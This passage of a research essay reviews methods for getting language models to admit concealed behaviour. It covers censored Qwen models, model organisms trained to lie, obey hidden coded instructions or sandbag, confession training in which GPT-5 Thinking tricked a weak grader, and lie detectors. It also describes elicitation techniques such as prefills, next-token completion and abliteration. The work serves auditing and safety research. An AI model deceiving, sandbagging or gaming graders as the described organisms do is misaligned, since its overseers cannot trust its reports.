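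If a prompt obtains admissions from 90% of guilty models and 90% of innocent ones, an admission is uninformative. If a second prompt obtains them from 90% of guilty models and only 5% of innocent ones, guilty models are 18 times as likely to admit guilt as innocent ones. An auditor who gave a model a 10% chance of guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, should then move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, after an admission. After a denial, the auditor should lower the chance of guilt to about 1%. Tests on guilty models alone can't distinguish the two prompts, because both obtain admissions from 90% of those models.

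### Censored models

Most research on concealment uses models that researchers have trained to hide something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies Chinese open-weight models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B usually replies that the government protects them. Occasionally it describes restrictions on language and religion, so it has the information.

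GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. In this selection, a falsehood scored 0 and a refusal scored 50, so the test set favors questions the model answers falsely over ones it declines.

To establish the truth, the researchers had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, answer each question 20 times. Other models extracted individual facts from these answers, merged duplicates and checked what remained. Only facts that appeared at least three times were kept, more than 1,500 in all. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each of the censored models' answers for honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts each answer stated or contradicted.

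Several of the methods change only the text given to the model. A system prompt can ask for complete honesty. In an *assistant prefill*, the researchers write the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Uyghur cultural traditions have reportedly been affected by", and the model continues from there. In a *user prefill*, the model continues the user's next message instead. *Next-token completion* removes the markers that separate the speakers' turns, leaving a plain document. In it, a "censored Chinese AI system" dodges the question, a criticism of the reply follows, and the text ends with the label "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. *Few-shot prompting* puts 16 general questions before the real one, each with a truthful answer the same model gave earlier.

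The other methods change the model or its activations. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, or on honest confessions after a deceptive reply. The training data includes nothing about the censored topics. Steering changes the activations using a vector associated with truthfulness. *Abliteration* edits the model's weights to remove a direction associated with refusals.

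| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Answers with a falsehood, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers with a falsehood, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Assistant prefill | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| User prefill | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Next-token completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
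| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0 on the same questions, with a falsehood in 3.9% of its answers. Next-token completion was the only method that ranked near the top for both Qwen models. Honesty fine-tuning did best on the smaller model but was no better than a system prompt on the larger one. A model that stops refusing may instead give false answers more often. Abliteration cut refusals to below 1% in both models, but the smaller one then included a falsehood in 58% of its answers.

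Some of the successful methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Filling the context with random chat examples unrelated to truthfulness also raised honesty, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. Asking the same question repeatedly helps too. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. By that measure, Qwen3-32B revealed 69% of the facts with no special method and 86% with few-shot prompting. Honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model from 26% to 73%.

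The two best text-only methods also worked on much larger models. Next-token completion raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15 to 83 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27 to 76. Few-shot prompting raised their scores from the same baselines to 77 and 51, respectively, and MiniMax-M2.5's from 27 to 75. None of these methods eliminated falsehoods.

The next-token document all but states that the official answer is wrong, and the researchers chose facts that a Chinese model would probably censor, so a model that had merely become more critical of the Chinese government would answer some questions correctly. But it could hardly guess that the manifesto behind Liu Xiaobo's detention was inspired by Czechoslovakia's Charter 77, so most of the gain is probably real knowledge. Adding questions on which the official answer is true would settle whether it is.

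For admissions, the study includes innocent cases, because the Qwen models sometimes answered truthfully. The researchers asked each model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. In another version, they presented the response as a different model's and asked the model to judge it. They excluded responses that weren't clearly truthful or untruthful. The likelihood ratios below follow from their published rates.

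| Model and request | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, judging "another model" | 80.9% | 8.3% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked to confess after honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, judging "another model" | 95.5% | 29.0% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked to confess | 20.5% | 51.6% | 0.4 |
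| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked to confess after honesty fine-tuning | 76.1% | 50.0% | 1.5 |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model's admissions of untruthful answers from 21% to 76%, but it also led the model to confess to half of its truthful answers. In the larger model, the training doubled false admissions and left true ones unchanged. Before training, the smaller model's admissions were weak evidence that its answer was *truthful*, although, judging by the published standard error, this finding seems to rest on only about 30 truthful answers.

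For both models, the one request that didn't ask for a confession was the most informative. An intermediary may therefore learn more by asking the target model to grade an anonymous answer than by pressing it to admit fault.

### Models trained to lie

Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) took the more usual approach and tested 32 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. The five main test settings all pushed models to lie, three through training and two through the situation in the prompt, much as MASK does. One trained family follows a coded instruction hidden in the user's message and denies having seen it. In another setting, a model that knows the answer to a question about hazardous science may give a wrong one when the question is framed harmfully.

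The best single method was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, using data unrelated to the tests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and then adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. An intermediary can supply only prompts, so 65% overstates what it could achieve with an unmodified model.

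The Anthropic team also tried to get models to reserve a specially marked block of text for honest statements. The models told the same lies inside the block as outside it. Training the assistant to be honest in general, and adding the markers only when asking the question, worked at least as well.

The models reached an AUROC of 0.82 when asked to classify their own statements as true or false, and using an honesty-tuned model as the classifier raised this only to 0.88. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, that detectors trained on some kinds of lie barely beat simple prompting on new kinds, and that larger models with only a prompt often beat the trained detectors.

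A more serious doubt concerns what the honesty training did to the tested models. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, rebuilt the hidden-instruction model from Llama 3.3 70B. The rebuilt model obeyed the coded instruction 81% of the time and confessed 0.6% of the time. They then applied self-report fine-tuning, a published honesty method that trains a model to admit factual errors in its previous answer.

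Confessions rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed the instruction only 8% of the time, so it was mostly confessing to something it no longer did. It also confessed on 28% of messages with no hidden instruction, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1. After training on Anthropic's honesty data, the model confessed on about 90% of messages with an instruction and 52% of those without one, a ratio of 1.7. Some confessions also had the wrong content. When asked whether it was following a side objective, the model replied that its last answer had not been the truth, as if it were still correcting its trivia answers.

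Training on five hundred examples of ordinary chat data had the same destructive effect, cutting obedience from 82% to 8%, so the hidden behavior was fragile whatever the training taught. Basani and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study used this kind of model without reporting whether the hidden behavior survived. That casts doubt on only part of the rise from 27% to 52%, since two of the five settings used no models trained to lie. An intermediary avoids this problem because it doesn't change the target model's weights, but it could still produce false confessions.

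### A separate reward for the confession

In the Word Chain puzzle, a model that criticized its own answer could lose the reward for that answer. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed this conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, they prompt it for a structured report in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied them, and states any uncertainties. A judge model scores the report for accuracy. The researchers use this score to reward only the report and the task score to reward only the answer.

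Suppose a coding model passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the fooled task grader awards it one point. If the model then admits what it did, it keeps that point and can earn another for an accurate report. If it denies the trick and the judge notices, it keeps only the first point. The model therefore loses no points by admitting the trick, although a judge who can't recognize the trick might reward a denial just as well.

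The researchers added confession training to the ordinary reinforcement learning of GPT-5 Thinking and tested the model in situations where models sometimes cheat or make things up. The model confessed fairly well before the training and improved modestly after it. In one experiment, the model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words its lines contained, but the rate at which it confessed to the wrong word counts rose to nearly 100%. The researchers did not do a matching run without confession training, so it isn't certain that the training caused the increase.

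It is also unclear whether the model became more honest. When the researchers examined mistaken confessions, they found none in which the model had deliberately left something out, and a later check of the version from before the training found none either. The training seems to have had little dishonesty to correct. It may have made the reports more thorough, which would still be useful.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) credits the confession method with a low false-negative rate, meaning that it misses few cases of misbehavior. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often a model confesses when it hasn't misbehaved. The method's main results don't include this rate, and one of the researchers later reported that these false confessions rose slightly on some tests. *Split Personality Training* itself puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off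 while the main model answers, so training the adapter can't erase the behavior it is supposed to report.

### Did the model believe otherwise?

A model's admission that it lied can be accurate only if it did lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false at the time. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim, or have learned the response as a reflex with no belief behind it. The study's argument builds on Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who argue that testing a deception detector requires clearly labeled examples of both honesty and deception.

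Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence of contrary beliefs in most of them. The models' creators had usually checked only that the models behaved as intended. One team acknowledged that its models, trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If such a model says "I underperformed on purpose", the statement matches its training history but may not describe anything it knew at the time. The censored Qwen models are a better test case because they demonstrably have the suppressed facts, but even they might give the official answer out of habit.

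To get clearer examples, the researchers trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model has one of seven secrets, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of failing math questions asked in English. The researchers put the secret in a system prompt, collected responses that included the model's reasoning, and had GPT-5.5 tidy them. They then trained the model on these responses without the system prompt. When someone asks a model with the gender secret about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information.

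Training had taught the models to write this reasoning, so the reasoning alone could be another reflex. The researchers therefore tested two kinds of secret on new tasks where the secret matters only indirectly. One task asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 models showed the trained assumption about gender on 78% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.5 models on 60%. An earlier "female user" model from other researchers had assumed a *male* user 23% of the time. The math models reasoned about failing on purpose on 94% of new math questions.

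Lie detectors work poorly on these models. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. On base models that a prompt had told to lie, three detectors that read activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained liars, two of them scored 0.52 and 0.50. The third, a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.65. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in, the same probe scored 0.85, so the training itself seems to hide the signal.

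A judge model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the lying model's actual belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Every verified lie is therefore one that some method can catch.

They also checked labels in the hazardous-science setting. In another group's data from Llama 3.3 70B, their automated check disputed 34% of the answers marked as lies, often because the answer listed as correct looked wrong. Anthropic's version did much better. The check flagged one label as wrong, which the researchers thought was right, and 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

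### What innocent models admit

Llama 3.3 70B is the base for many model organisms, and its self-reports are unreliable even when it has nothing to conceal. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four behaviors from AuditBench, with 40 questions on each. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Small changes in wording could reverse the answer of a model that had not been trained to exploit flaws in reward models. It said yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" A version that had been trained to exploit them gave the same two answers, so neither question helped the researchers tell the models apart. An intermediary rewarded for admissions would learn to ask the first question, and it would appear very successful if tested only on models that do have a hidden objective.

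Open questions that require the model to name its specific secret seem to work much better. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, the *students*, on the replies that 14 AuditBench models, each trained to conceal a behavior, gave to ordinary chat prompts. They hoped the students would pick up the behavior more readily than the habit of hiding it. When a system prompt pressed for disclosure, the original models confessed to their particular behavior in 22% of replies on average, and the students in 65% at their peak.

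The researchers then trained a student in the same way on replies from a model with no secret. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, this student described the behavior in at most 1.5% of replies. The published averages imply that the guilty students named those 12 behaviors about 59% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 40. The exceptions were promoting itself and fostering emotional bonds, at 16.5% each. The guilty students named those two 97% and 100% of the time, so the ratio is about 6. When pressed to name a goal, the innocent model often made up one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer, and these goals resemble the two behaviors. It did this even before the extra training, so the pressure in the prompt was the main cause.

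The guilty students' admissions also contained information that the innocent model couldn't have supplied. One original model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Its student learned only from single replies, which couldn't show such a change, yet described the behavior in over 80% of answers. Prasanna and colleagues gave three randomly chosen answers to another model that didn't know the secret. It identified at least the secret's topic 78% of the time from the students' answers and 38% of the time from the original models' answers.

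Some of the best-known figures include no innocent cases. Anthropic's rise from 27% to 65% comes from settings that all push the model to lie, and the main confession-training results cover only cases where the model has something to confess. Anthropic's self-classification score does include honest statements, because computing an AUROC requires them.

Rewarding an intermediary only for admissions does not discourage false ones. Including innocent target models in its training makes it possible to penalize them. For example, the intermediary could gain a point for each admission from a guilty model and lose a point for each from an innocent one, with both kinds appearing equally often. A prompt that draws admissions from 90% of both kinds would then score zero on average, while one that draws them from 90% of guilty models and 5% of innocent ones would average 0.425 points per model.

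The models without a secret need to resemble the models with one in every other way. Basani and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change how readily a model confesses, so a base model would be a poor control for a fine-tuned one. A model fine-tuned to the same extent on something harmless would be a fairer control.

The size of the penalty for false admissions also matters. Suppose one prompt gets admissions from 90% of guilty models and 5% of innocent ones, while a gentler prompt gets them from 60% and 1%. If a false admission loses as many points as a true one earns, the first prompt scores higher. But the gentler prompt has a likelihood ratio of 60, so if only one model in a hundred is guilty, an admission raises the chance of guilt to 38%, compared with 15% for the first prompt. The gentler prompt earns the intermediary a higher score only if a false admission loses more than 7.5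 times as many points as a true one earns.
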